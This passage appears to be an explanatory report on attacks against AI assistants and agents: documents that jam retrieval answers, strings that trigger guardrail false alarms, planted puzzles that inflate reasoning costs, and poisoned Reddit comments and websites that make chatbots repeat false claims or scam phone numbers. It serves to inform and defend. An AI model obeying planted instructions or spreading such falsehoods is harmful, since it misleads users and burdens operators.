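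The researchers tested the blockers on six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, using 100 questions from a collection of Wikipedia documents and 100 from a collection of web pages. They counted a question as jammed only if the system answered it without the blocker but not with it. Blockers made by trial and error jammed 28% to 73% of questions, depending on the model, the collection and the type of refusal. A Llama 2 model was among the most vulnerable, at 58% to 72%, and Mistral was the least vulnerable, at 28% to 45%. Direct orders jammed up to 90% of questions in some settings but far fewer in others, and the fluent texts jammed 1% to 53%. The system prompt in these tests told the models to reply "I don't know" if they could not answer, which may have made them more likely to decline to answer.

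The same Llama 2 model had the best overall trustworthiness score on a public safety benchmark. Shafran and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks partly reward reluctance to answer, and a blocker exploits that reluctance. The explanation is plausible, but their comparison on that benchmark covered only three models.

Trial and error would be slow against a real shop. The program needed 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions to the system and as many edits to the document. If the shop's software indexed new reviews once a day, the edits would take 14 years. An attacker could prepare the blocker on a private copy of the system, but would have to guess the model correctly. Blockers written for one of the six models jammed at most 19% of questions on another, and at most 13% on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a small test directly against GPT-4o, the method jammed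 one question in ten.

Customers also phrase questions in their own words. When the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo reword each question, the search usually still found the blocker, but the blocker jammed at most 16% of the reworded questions. A plainly worded instruction in a review is therefore a more realistic threat to the shop than optimised gibberish, which a perplexity filter can also detect.

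### How other documents protect an answer

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same three kinds of blocker on a system that used GPT-4o mini. The tests used five standard collections of questions and documents, plus a medium and a large expansion of each, made by adding more texts that contained the correct answers. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the five collections.

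| How the attacker wrote the text | Standard collections | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 68–100% | 0–3% | 0–2% |
| Fluent text from a language model | 62–99% | 0–13% | 0–5% |
| Trial and error | 35–80% | 0–3% | 0–2% |

The attacks mostly failed in the expanded collections because the search no longer returned the planted texts. For most questions in one standard collection, only one of the five documents returned had the correct answer, which left four places for other material. After the expansion, documents with correct answers filled more of the five places. For the direct order in that collection, a score for how well the search retrieved the planted texts fell from 0.75 to 0.06 out of 1.

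The rates for the standard collections are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the benchmark lets the attacker plant more than one text per question. This may partly explain why the fluent texts did so much better here.

The number of other documents that answer a question therefore matters more than the attacker's skill at writing. One blocker will probably never reach the model if forty reviews mention the kettle's fault, but it has little competition if only one policy page covers returning a used kettle. Someone who wants to hide the only news article about his conviction is also well placed to do so.

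Other attacks try to block a whole subject by making the system refuse any question that contains a trigger, such as a company's name. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on a standard collection. AgentPoison made the system refuse 99% of questions with the trigger, BadRAG 35%, and Phantom none. The BadRAG and Phantom papers had reported better results. AgentPoison requires the attacker to know the contents of the document store and the inner workings of the search model. Even with this knowledge, it succeeded at most 5% of the time in the expanded collections.

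Longer conversations also make jamming harder. A customer who has been discussing a kettle may ask, "And if I've used it?" Some systems use the earlier messages to rewrite such a question before searching, so the search no longer uses the wording the attacker expected. The benchmark's attacks were less successful against one such system.

### False alarms in a guardrail

Many operators add a guardrail, a separate filter or model that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe. Guardrails sometimes block harmless messages, and Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that an attacker can cause this deliberately.

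In their main scenario, the user's software places each message in a template before sending it to the model. An attacker alters the template, either through a flaw in the software or by offering a doctored template for download. Let f be 1 if the guardrail blocks a request and 0 if it lets the request through. For every harmless message u, the attacker wants

f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + t′) = 1

where t is the original template and t′ the altered one. The user sends the same message as before, but the guardrail now blocks it.

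To find text with this effect, a program starts with a dangerous request. It replaces and deletes tokens to make the text shorter and its meaning less obvious, keeping only versions that the guardrail still blocks. The result is a nearly meaningless string with a few alarming word fragments left in it.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested this method on three generations of Llama Guard, a guardrail whose weights Meta publishes. Using the weights, they found strings of about 30 characters that, when placed at the end of a message, made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of harmless requests. Newer generations were no harder to attack. When the program inserted the string at a random point in the message, the attack succeeded 53.5% of the time against the first generation, 79.6% against the second and 83.5% against the third.

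Attackers who could only send messages and read the replies did less well. They succeeded 51% to 87% of the time against Llama Guard 3, depending on where they inserted the string, and 12% to 16% of the time against GPT-4o. The GPT-4o test measured refusals by the model itself, without a separate guardrail. The researchers suggest that reasoning made GPT-4o more resistant, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o does not write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

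The attack worked best on short messages, which help desks often receive. In principle, a planted review could also trigger a guardrail that checks the whole context instead of just the customer's message. The study did not test this, and the string might have less effect when several pages of other text surround it.

One variant of the attack does change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmless questions paired with refusals, after which it refused 57.4% of other harmless requests. With 20 examples and a trigger, an ordinary polite sentence that the attacker adds to the template, it refused 77.8% of requests containing the trigger. That rate applies only when the trigger is present, although the paper's introduction describes the model as universally denying 78% of requests. GPT-4o refused only 2.3% without a trigger and 12.5% with one. All the models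 and guardrails in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

### Hidden puzzles

Training-time attacks such as P-DoS and *BadThink* lengthen a model's output by changing its weights, but a retrieved document can also make a reasoning model write far more before it answers. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hides a puzzle in a page that the model retrieves. The surrounding text gives the model a reason to solve the puzzle before answering, and to leave at most a small trace in the answer, such as one extra word. The user still gets a correct answer, but the application's operator pays for the text the model generates while solving the puzzle.

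Problems that people find easier can make a model reason for longer than harder ones. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 for questions on quantum physics. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model reasons longest when a task has many small steps it can check, because each failed check sends it back to an earlier step. For most of their tests, they used Markov decision processes, which involve calculating the value of a series of choices with uncertain results.

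They tested nine models on questions that required a retrieved page. The same general-purpose puzzle text went into every page, whatever its subject. These are the results for seven of the models on a set of factual questions:

| Model | Reasoning tokens, clean page | Reasoning tokens, planted puzzle | Accuracy, clean page | Accuracy, planted puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 960 | 10,590 | 73% | 70% |
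| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 76% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 84% | 80% |
| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 89% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 78% | 83% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 46-fold increase in o1's reasoning tokens, from 160 to 7,440, on a set of easier questions. In the table above, the increase was only 13-fold, from 570 to 7,150. The puzzle added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, and the ratio was higher for the easier questions only because they needed so little reasoning without the puzzle. The number of added tokens is therefore more useful than the ratio to an operator estimating the damage.

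Accuracy sometimes fell. On murder mysteries that required several steps of reasoning, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66%. A puzzle written to fit the page's subject and refined through repeated testing raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens without changing its accuracy. When attacked with the same method, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 12,800 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%.

A later version of the paper adds coding agents, which read files from many sources. Kumar and colleagues planted puzzles in skill files, which explain to an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Reasoning rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, and all the resulting programs still passed their tests. (The paper's abstract gives a 17-fold increase for coding agents, but the highest average in its detailed results is 12.7.)

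More recent models were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated about 3,900 reasoning tokens under the attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to robots that read text in their surroundings. Only text that seems to call for more reasoning reliably slows these robots down.

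### Short prompts with very long answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, studied attackers who send the puzzles themselves, through a free or fixed-price account. Nobody plants text for another user to retrieve, but other users can still suffer if the service runs short of computing capacity. Liu and colleagues measure an attack by its amplification ratio:

amplification = (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ prompt tokens

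Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. To score the puzzles, they trained a small network to predict the length of a target model's reply from the target's internal state just after it has read the puzzle. A prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds, however long the reply would have been. Sending each puzzle to the target and counting the tokens in the reply would take longer as the puzzles improved. In one test, the time per puzzle rose from 23 to 191 seconds.

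The shortest puzzles averaged 60 tokens and drew replies of about 17,100 tokens, an amplification factor of 287. A version with somewhat longer puzzles drew the longest replies, averaging 18,759 tokens across ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 24,701 tokens, Gemini 3 wrote 21,646 and GPT-5 wrote 6,783. For simple factual questions, the same three models wrote between about 400 and 1,230 tokens. An operator cannot treat every long reply as a sign of an attack, because difficult but legitimate questions also produce long replies. Problems from a mathematics competition drew 9,591 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11,534 from Gemini 3.

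Liu and colleagues also retested the hidden puzzles from *OverThink*. The attack still worked on GPT-5, which wrote 11,301 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote 10,754. DeepSeek-R1 wrote only 1,067, far fewer than in the original tests, so the effect depends on details of the set-up as well as on the model.

To estimate the harm to other users, the researchers simulated a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. When 10% of requests were malicious and replies could run to about 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took up 64.3% of the computing time. If a malicious request takes 16 times as long as an ordinary one, then in every 100 requests, the ten malicious ones take as long as 160 ordinary requests, compared with 90 for the rest. The number of ordinary requests that the server completed fell from 8.5 to 4.3 a minute. Commercial services process many requests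 at once and can add machines, so the simulation is better at showing how the harm arises than at predicting its size.

### What the extra tokens cost

Suppose the shop pays $10 per million tokens, its assistant answers 100,000 questions a day, and a normal answer takes 800 tokens, including the reasoning. The daily bill is

100,000 × 800 = 80 million tokens, or $800

If every answer takes 20,000 tokens, about the average that Liu and colleagues reached, the bill becomes

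100,000 × 20,000 = 2 billion tokens, or $20,000

A single planted document would not normally do this much damage, because it affects only the questions that bring it up. If p is the share of questions affected, the average answer takes

800 × (1 − p) + 20,000 × p

tokens. When p is 1%, the average is 992 tokens and the bill is $992. When p is 5%, the bill is $1,760, more than twice the normal amount. An attacker who wants to hurt the shop would therefore choose a document that many customers' questions retrieve, such as the page on delivery times.

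The contract determines who bears the cost. A shop that pays per token bears it directly. When people use a chatbot through a fixed monthly subscription, the company that runs it absorbs the cost. Either operator may respond by limiting the length of answers or the number of questions, which makes the service worse for everyone.

### Agents that take too long

An agent can waste more time than a chatbot because it works in many steps, each building on the record of the earlier ones. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this. A short planted text, for example in a product listing, leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. That page contains a long reasoning task and instructions to keep reasoning at length from then on. Both stay in the agent's record, so they also slow down every later step.

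Li and colleagues split the attack in two because agents often shorten or summarise the pages they read. A long puzzle in a crowded product listing might lose its middle, but a short text is more likely to be kept. The attacker can then design the second page so that the agent reads all of it.

They tested agents that shop, handle email or operate a computer. These are the results for the shopping agents, measured after the agent had opened the attacker's page:

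| Model | Time, no attack | Time, attack | Increase in reasoning tokens | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1-fold | 92% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7-fold | 95% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion weights | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1-fold | 96% | 96.3% |

The agents still chose the right product, but a customer would wait five minutes instead of half a minute. If the shop's software times out after two minutes, she gets no answer, and the shop still pays for the work.

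These figures overstate the attack's overall success, because the agent does not always open the page. When the researchers had full access to the model, they got the agent to open it 89% to 95% of the time. Without that access, the rate was 39% to 58%, and they tested this only on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even an agent that opens the page does not always take up the task. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo shopping agent, 58% opened the page and 82% of those took up the task, so the attack would work from start to finish in about

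0.58 × 0.82 ≈ 0.48

or 48% of cases. This assumes that the two rates are independent, which Li and colleagues treat as an approximation. The search for a suitable planted text was cheap, at about $10 for this agent.

### Attacks outside research

None of these studies documents a real attack by jamming, guardrail false alarms or planted reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues simulated the overloaded server, and Kumar and colleagues deliberately kept their tests on commercial models small. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no one has tried, because these attacks look like ordinary problems. Assistants often reply that they lack information, and guardrails often block harmless questions. In an exhaustion attack, the customer may get the right answer and have nothing to report. The shop would see only a higher bill, and it would have to rule out more customers, harder questions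 and a change in the model before it suspected a planted document.

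## How does planted text get assistants to repeat false claims?

An attacker can also make an assistant give prompt, polite answers that are false. Suppose a shop's assistant falsely tells a customer that her kettle's lining contains lead. Either the model learned this claim in training, or the shop's software found it on a web page just before the model answered. The attacker has to do different work in each case.

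### Falsehoods learned in training

If enough documents in the pretraining data follow the kettle's name with a remark about lead, the model will give "lead" a higher probability whenever the text mentions the kettle's lining. The weights don't record which documents had this effect, so the model cannot link to them. The false claim also stays in the model after the owners take those documents down.

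A patient may act on a medical falsehood before checking it. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a paper on health communication, cites the 2025 study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* as a demonstration that medical language models are vulnerable to manipulated training data. According to the paper, models also often add a rationale to false medical claims, with causes and scientific-sounding language, which makes the claims more plausible and easier to remember. A model could turn a planted sentence about a vaccine into a full paragraph, with a biological mechanism that the attacker never wrote.

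However, the attacker has little control over the outcome. Planted text has no effect until a company has collected it, trained a model on it and released that model. True statements in the same data also counteract it. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, clean training reduced the planted facts to a bias towards the false version.

The delay helps investigators work out where a false claim came from. If a chatbot repeats a week-old hoax, it almost certainly found the hoax by searching. For older claims, an investigator can turn off web search and ask again. If the chatbot still repeats the claim, the model either learned it in training or made it up, as models sometimes do without any attacker.

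### Falsehoods found while answering

When a chatbot searches the web, its software turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks the pages that match. The software then passes the top few pages, or a short excerpt of each, to the model, which uses them to write an answer. For a planted page to spread a false claim, it has to rank highly, the right words have to be in the text the model receives, and the model has to repeat the claim in its answer.

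Ranking measures how well a page fits a query and how prominent it is, not whether it is true. A page that answers the exact question in one plain sentence has an advantage at every step, because it matches the query, fits into an excerpt and is easy to copy. Marketers already write pages this way for their clients and call this generative engine optimisation (GEO). Researchers have found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a page appears in a generated answer. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told the trade magazine AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective.

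Like the blocker documents described earlier, a planted page works best when few other pages cover the same subject. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) used the term data void for a subject on which a search finds little reliable material. If an attacker invents a laboratory report about lead in one particular kettle, only his own pages mention the report, and newspapers won't have denied it because they haven't heard of it. An attacker can therefore create a data void and fill it in the same post by making up a specific enough detail.

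Posts by ordinary users are the easiest place to plant text, and chatbots rely on them heavily. An industry analysis of more than four billion citations found that Reddit, a site of user-run discussion groups called subreddits, was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity. Citing Reddit can make sense, because someone who wants to cancel an internet contract will probably learn more from a customer who has done it than from the provider. But the software may also mistake a joke for real experience. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue on pizza, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke.

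Moderators remove a lot of false material, but not always quickly. One editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and other editors didn't find out for over a decade.

### Thirteen words on Reddit

In June 2026, several news outlets reported that researchers at Cornell could manipulate AI search with a short Reddit comment. The reports were based on *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). A deep-research agent splits a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. The attacker cannot know which searches the agent will make, and the number of searches might dilute the effect of any single bad page.

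The team found that it often doesn't, because different searches on a subject keep returning the same pages. They put 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software, brunch and cancelling a subscription, to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. To find the most useful target, the team calculated each page's recurrence:

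recurrence = questions on the subject for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions on the subject

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison. An attacker who comments on such a page can reach everyone who asks about the subject, however they phrase the question.

The researchers did not post anything online. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and, whenever the target page was among them, added about 13 words recommending a product or business that did not exist. The agents usually saw only an excerpt of about 25 words from each page, so the added text made up roughly a third of what they read from the poisoned one. These are the results with a single poisoned page:

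| Agent | Poisoned page retrieved | Fake name in the report, if retrieved | Fake name in the report, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. For Co-STORM,

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

The paper's abstract gives the share of generated reports containing the fake name as 38% to 51%, but the detailed results show that this range covers only runs in which the agent retrieved the poisoned page. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. Poisoning three pages instead of one raised it to between 33% and 46%.

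Success varied with the product recommended and the length of the planted text. When STORM had retrieved the poisoned page, it always recommended a fictional roadside assistance company but never a fictional cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one more breakdown service fits easily into a discussion of such services, while models treat an unknown currency with more caution. Very short texts also did worse. In reports on cancelling a contract with the cable company Comcast, eight words got the fake name into 15% to 43% of those for which the page had been retrieved. With about 21 words, Co-STORM included the name in all such reports.

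In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with the planted text at the end. That text made up at most 4% of everything they retrieved, but the fake name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved the text. None of the three agents filters content within a page, so an agent that retrieves a page also retrieves the planted comment.

This test is more convincing than the one with excerpts, because that simulation always included the planted words in the 25-word excerpt. A real attacker could not be sure that a search engine would choose those words from the page. The team also did not test how long such a comment would survive moderation. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports. A stronger model might be harder to fool, or it might find the comment faster.

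The researchers did not test planted text on commercial agents, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes the research as showing that a short text can manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers could not intercept these agents' searches, and they considered it unethical to publish poisoned text on the live web. Instead, they counted what OpenAI's and Google's agents cited in answer to the same questions. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's agent, or three citations in 176 reports. Gemini therefore looks exposed to this attack and OpenAI's agent much less so, although OpenAI's agent may have read user posts without citing them.

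After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a subreddit about medical supplements told the researchers that people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from supplement forums through Co-STORM, with planted text that recommended an invented compound. Co-STORM retrieved the text for 99 questions and recommended the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. This rate is well below those for brunch and breakdown services, mainly because the questions were more varied and had fewer pages in common. But people might swallow what a report like this recommends, and the US drug regulator has not approved many of the compounds discussed in these forums.

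### The dispute over the Pravda network

Companies may plant false claims to sell supplements, and governments may do it to change what chatbots report about a war. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of websites linked to the Kremlin. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was flooding the web with falsehoods so that AI companies would train on them or chatbots would find them in searches. This tactic is known as LLM grooming.

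Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, came to a very different result. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Since chatbots vary their answers, they asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave

4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 repetitions × 13 questions = 416 answers

Only 21 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim, and 14 of these came from Gemini. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, nearly all from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could lead a reader who doesn't know the site to think the question is open.

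The choice of questions explains some of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues took five of theirs from NewsGuard's report. Three more concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked. They wrote the last five to match very specific Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, which no reputable source had covered. The links to Pravda sites were distributed as follows:

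| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard relied on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. A test that used only well-known claims would have found no Pravda links.

The two groups also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. They object that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that identified it as disinformation, and that it did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules. If that is right, nobody outside NewsGuard can work out how much of the 33% comes from answers that warned the claim was disinformation.

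Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, rather than grooming, explain most of the false answers. They reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for all types of question, but the links appeared only where reliable sources were scarce. They also considered whether the chatbots had made up the false claims, which seems unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answer to the same question and none invented web addresses.

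The evidence for data voids is good, but it doesn't count against grooming as strongly as Alyukov and colleagues suggest. They note that people may create data voids on purpose. Someone who publishes a detailed story about a laboratory that nobody else has written about has created a data void and filled it. A chatbot that then links to the story is doing what its publisher would hope for. The answers would look the same whether the Pravda network wrote its pages for chatbots, search engines or human readers, so testing the answers can't establish what its owners intended. The results do count against the more alarming idea that the network has changed what chatbots tell people about the war in general, because the chatbots never linked to Pravda when handling the well-known claims.

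Their 5% is also less precise than 416 answers would suggest. The researchers used only 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots changed their verdict just 3% to 4% of the time when asked the same question again, so the repetitions added little new information. Replacing one question that every chatbot always answered correctly with one they always got wrong would have added 32 false answers and raised the rate to 13%.

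### Why the percentages do not form a trend

NewsGuard published its 33% in March 2025, and Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers in April. Nobody would conclude that chatbots became six times more reliable in a month. Yet people make the same kind of comparison when they line up audits from different years and read them as progress or decline. The rates in this section come from very different measurements:

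| Test | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim, possibly with a warning | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| The same answers | The same 13 questions | Linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 176 requests for advice, one page poisoned | Naming an invented product or business | 22–37% |
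| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 460 questions on supplements | Naming an invented compound | 10% |

The scoring rule alone can change a rate severalfold. Four answers in the April test both confirmed a claim and linked to Pravda. If an auditor counted every answer that did either, the total would be

21 + 34 − 4 = 51 answers, or 12%

If she counted only the answers that used a Pravda link to support a claim, the figure would be 1%. The figure depends just as much on which chatbots are included. Without Gemini, 7 of the remaining 312 answers confirmed a false claim, or about 2%.

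An audit's date also affects its result. When journalists write about a hoax, their articles fill the data void, and the next chatbot that searches for the claim finds the correction. A second test with the same questions would show an improvement even if the company had not changed the chatbot. If the auditors replace old claims with fresh ones, they find new voids, and the rate of repeated false claims may stay high even as the chatbots improve. To measure a trend, an auditor would have to keep the scoring and the type of question the same, choose claims of about the same age each time, and report every chatbot separately.

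None of these percentages is the chance that a person who opens a chatbot today will read a planted falsehood. The rates depend on questions that ordinary people may never ask. Alyukov and colleagues point out that a user has to ask something very specific about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail. In the simulated attacks on research agents, the researchers supplied the planted text themselves, so those rates don't account for how such text would reach an agent in practice.

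### The president and the rabies

In June 2026, Search Assist, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, told users that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members write false stories for AI systems to pick up. The group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In the story, Vice President JD Vance died of rabies on 5 June after biting Trump, who had heard the bite would give him superpowers, and Trump died on 7 June.

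Most readers would see that this was a joke, but DuckDuckGo's software found something that looked like confirmation. A fake news site, apparently written largely by AI, had published a story based on the group's posts, according to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), which draws on reporting by Futurism. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, lists the two sources that the answer cited as a false article from an outlet called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

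The design of Search Assist probably made this easier. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, it writes a brief answer from what it finds on the web and links to one or two sources. Two sources offer some protection if they are independent, but here one had copied the hoax from Reddit and the other was unrelated to it. Together they still made the answer look properly researched. A president's death would have been front-page news everywhere, but the software evidently did not treat the absence of such reports as evidence against the claim.

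The timing shows that the answer came from a search. Reports of it appeared on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, which was too soon for any company to have collected the posts, trained a model on them and released it. DuckDuckGo also doesn't train the models itself. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists the models its AI features use, including small ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. He blames the episode partly on the coordinated hoax and partly on AI that aggregates its sources badly.

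TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's aim as feeding bad material to future AI systems until they become less useful, which would be training-time poisoning. The group's best-known success, however, was a run-time attack on a search summary in DuckDuckGo's Search Assist. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist and promised updates. It was able to correct the answer quickly, without retraining anything.

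Reddit took no action against the group. A spokesperson told AdNews that it was "clearly satire" and so generally wouldn't count as misleading under the site's rules. That is reasonable for people who visit the group, who can see its name and the silly details around each claim. But a Search Assist user saw a short statement with a date and a cause of death. Readers recognize satire partly from where it appears, so software that copies a claim elsewhere can make it look serious.

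### Fake support numbers

A wrong phone number is harder to spot than a false claim about whether the president is alive, which anyone can check. A customer who asks a chatbot for an airline's number doesn't already know it, and one phone number looks much like another.

Criminals have been planting false phone numbers since at least 2025. That December, the security company Aurascape described pages that listed scam numbers for airlines in a simple question-and-answer format, which a model can easily quote. In several of its tests, AI systems gave the correct number but had still drawn on pages with false ones, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem. Aurascape predicts that more of the false numbers will get through. This may be true, but a security company has a commercial interest in predicting it.

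By September 2026, the scam had spread well beyond airlines. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports on a study by security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, who found active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and several large American banks. A customer who calls a planted number reaches a professional-sounding call centre that offers to change her flight and charges far more than the airline would.

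The attackers put thousands of new posts a day on social networks and on government and university websites. They probably choose government and university sites because search engines tend to rank them highly, and because a careless administrator may leave a comment form or upload page open. They write the numbers with emojis and unusual characters, which get past filters but are still readable to a model. Removing a post doesn't always help, because archived copies stay online and AI systems still find them. Several posts with the same false number can also look like independent confirmation, as the fake news site did for the rabies story.

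The researchers struggled to find anyone who would take responsibility. Most of the affected companies they contacted replied, correctly, that nobody had broken into their systems. Google treated misleading AI answers as outside its programme that pays people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because it could not reproduce the findings, and noted that a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

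That variation is a poor reason to close the case. Suppose a chatbot gives the false number in one answer out of 20. The chance that an engineer sees only correct answers in ten attempts is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%

She would more likely than not conclude that there was no problem, even though one customer in 20 was calling a criminal. On the other hand, the figure of 374 counts the brands that the attackers targeted, not false answers, let alone people who paid. A brand can be on the list even if chatbots nearly always give its real phone number.

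### Local news for AI crawlers

Local elections are natural data voids. A newspaper may publish one article about the candidates for a county office, or none. A voter might then ask a chatbot which candidate has the better housing policy, a question that perhaps nobody has answered in writing.

Fake local news sites have begun to supply answers to chatbots. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of these sites, with names like "Wolverine State Report", that the Israeli security company VisionHeight reported in October 2026. The company first counted 37 sites in six US states, then found 460 pages covering at least 14 states. Each state has five or six sites, some posing as newspapers and others as opinion magazines, and they cite one another.

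The pages are hardly readable. They repeat hundreds of times, with small changes in wording, that a certain candidate is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing, taxes, or some other issue. This repetition makes sense if the pages were written for search systems, because each version matches a slightly different question. The sites' settings also expressly allowed the major American AI companies' programs to collect their pages, whereas many news organisations block such programs. These settings are better evidence of the owners' intentions than anybody has for the Pravda network.

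There is much less evidence that it worked. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity had cited one of the sites, the Tarheel State Report, as the first source for an answer. Johnson mentions no other chatbot by name, though most of the company's research concerned the AI answers in Google's search results. The planted statements are also harder to deal with than a false phone number, because "the stronger choice on housing" is an opinion and a fact-checker cannot mark it as false. The deception is in the invented newspapers, which make one person's campaign message look like the view of half a dozen local editors. VisionHeight has not attributed the network to anyone.

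## How far do false answers spread among people?

A false answer can reach many people in two ways. In common-source spread, one planted page leads an assistant to give the same false answer to many users who ask separately. In person-to-person spread, someone who has read the answer tells other people, some of whom tell others. Only person-to-person spread is viral in the proper sense. Epidemiologists make the same distinction between an outbreak from a contaminated well and an outbreak of flu.

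Fake airline phone numbers spread from a common source. A thousand travellers could call the scammers even if none of them shared the number, and new calls would stop soon after chatbots stopped giving it out. But a rumour about lead in a kettle can keep circulating in neighbourhood groups long after the shop has deleted the review that started it.

False answers in private chats are more likely to spread from a common source than from person to person, because only the user sees each answer. The user can still share it by posting a screenshot or pasting the text elsewhere. Grok's public replies on X don't have to be copied out of a private chat first, since anyone reading the discussion can repost them.

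### A simple model

Suppose 10,000 people read a false answer, and each reader passes it on to R new people on average. If R is 0.4, the first readers tell 4,000 others, who tell 1,600, who tell 640, and so on. As long as R is below 1, these rounds shrink and add up to

total readers = first readers ÷ (1 − R)

This gives about 16,700 readers when R is 0.4 and 100,000 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the claim spreads until it runs out of new people. (All the numbers in this model are invented.)

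R depends on what readers do:

R = share who believe the claim × share of believers who pass it on × new people each of them reaches

If half of the readers believe the claim, a tenth of those pass it on, and each reaches 8 new people, R is 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.4. If each reaches 18 new people instead, R is 0.9.

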